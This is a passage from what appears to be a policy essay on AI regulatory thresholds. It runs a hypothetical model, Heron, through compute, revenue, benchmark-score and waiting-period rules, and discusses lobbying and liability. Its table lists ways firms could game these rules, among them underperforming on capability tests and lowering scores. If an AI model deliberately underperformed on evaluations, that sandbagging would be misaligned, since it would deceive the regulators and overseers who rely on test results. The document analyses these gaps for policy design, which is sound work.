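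Inspectors would need good records to enforce any of this. Of the three measurements Anthropic proposed in September, the division of computing power is the easiest to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A regulator could compare a company's figures with its chip purchases and electricity bills. The other two measurements depend much more on judgement.

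### One model under every rule

A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how much the choice of rule design matters. It scores two points below the best model in the world and took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which would cost about $85 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Its developer has 60 employees, $40 million in revenue, a research budget of $200 million and 1,500 business customers in the EU.

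| Rule | Does it cover Heron? | Who decides | What a firm could game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (SB 53) | No | The firm, by its own count | Leave out some of the later training; distil a larger model |
| Presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU) | Yes | The firm notifies; the Commission hears any rebuttal | Undercount; argue that the model is less able than it is |
| Designation under Annex XIII (EU) | Probably, on ability; not on reach | The Commission | Underperform on tests; sell through resellers to keep registered users down |
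| Within five points of the best score | Yes, for a few months | Whoever runs the tests | Lower the score; wait for a rival's better model |
| Compute figure with yearly review | Only if a review brings it below 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | A legislature or agency | Lobby for delay |
| Revenue above $500 million (SB 53's heavier duties) | No | Accountants | Delay revenue; license the model to a bigger company |
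| Research spending above $1 billion and a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (SB 27) | No; it passes only the compute test | Accountants and the firm | Book research as product development |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Unclear | An agency | Improve in many small steps; describe research as safety work |

The last answer is unclear because "significantly greater capabilities" depends on which model is used for comparison. Heron may be far better than its maker's previous model, but it is slightly worse than the best model elsewhere. Anthropic's own 14-day promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so it wouldn't apply to a model like Heron.

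A rule that misses Heron isn't always a mistake. A firm with $200 million to spend can't run millions of copies of a model or test thousands of research ideas at once, so it is unlikely to start an intelligence explosion by itself. A rule meant to prevent one can reasonably apply only to developers with big budgets. But a single copy may be enough to break into a hospital's or power company's network, so a rule about cyberattacks should depend on what the model can do, however small its maker.

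The exemption could even help the small firm. Under SB 27, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, a large developer could sell its newest model to customers during the wait but couldn't use it for its own frontier research. Heron's maker could then buy access and use the model for research that the company next door had to postpone. A drafter could close this gap by restricting what customers do with a new model, but someone would have to monitor them.

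### What flexibility costs

Of these rules, the EU's designation power adapts best to a case like Heron, but it also leaves Heron's maker least sure of its position. The firm can read Annex XIII, but the annex doesn't give the weight of each item, and a designated firm must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. American computer makers complained of similar uncertainty in the 1980s, when the agreement with Japan was unpublished and licensing decisions seemed arbitrary to them.

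Publishing a number doesn't always remove uncertainty. After 1996 the computer limits were public, but exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer in China was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

Flexible rules also attract lobbying, because each revision gives interested parties another chance to shape them. In October 2026 somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the condition for blocking a model also included a casualty figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise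 it (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). David Sacks, by contrast, attacked the draft as a threat to start-ups.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader in front. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent agency to set the waiting period.

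Other laws can limit the damage when a threshold is out of date. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm from their carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Liability would give Heron's maker a reason to be careful while no threshold covered the system. But courts award damages after the harm, and a firm with $40 million in revenue couldn't pay for a national blackout.

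AI thresholds are harder to update than the export controls on computers were. Computer makers wanted higher limits, and the spread of technology also required them, so industry pressure eventually moved the number in the right direction. A compute threshold has to fall to keep covering the same dangerous ability, and each reduction brings more companies under the law. Those companies will resist, and they get what they want if the threshold stays where it is.

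The law could instead lower the threshold every year unless the agency published reasons for keeping it unchanged. Companies that thought the new figure was too low would then have to produce evidence, which would give the agency the information it needed for a proper review.
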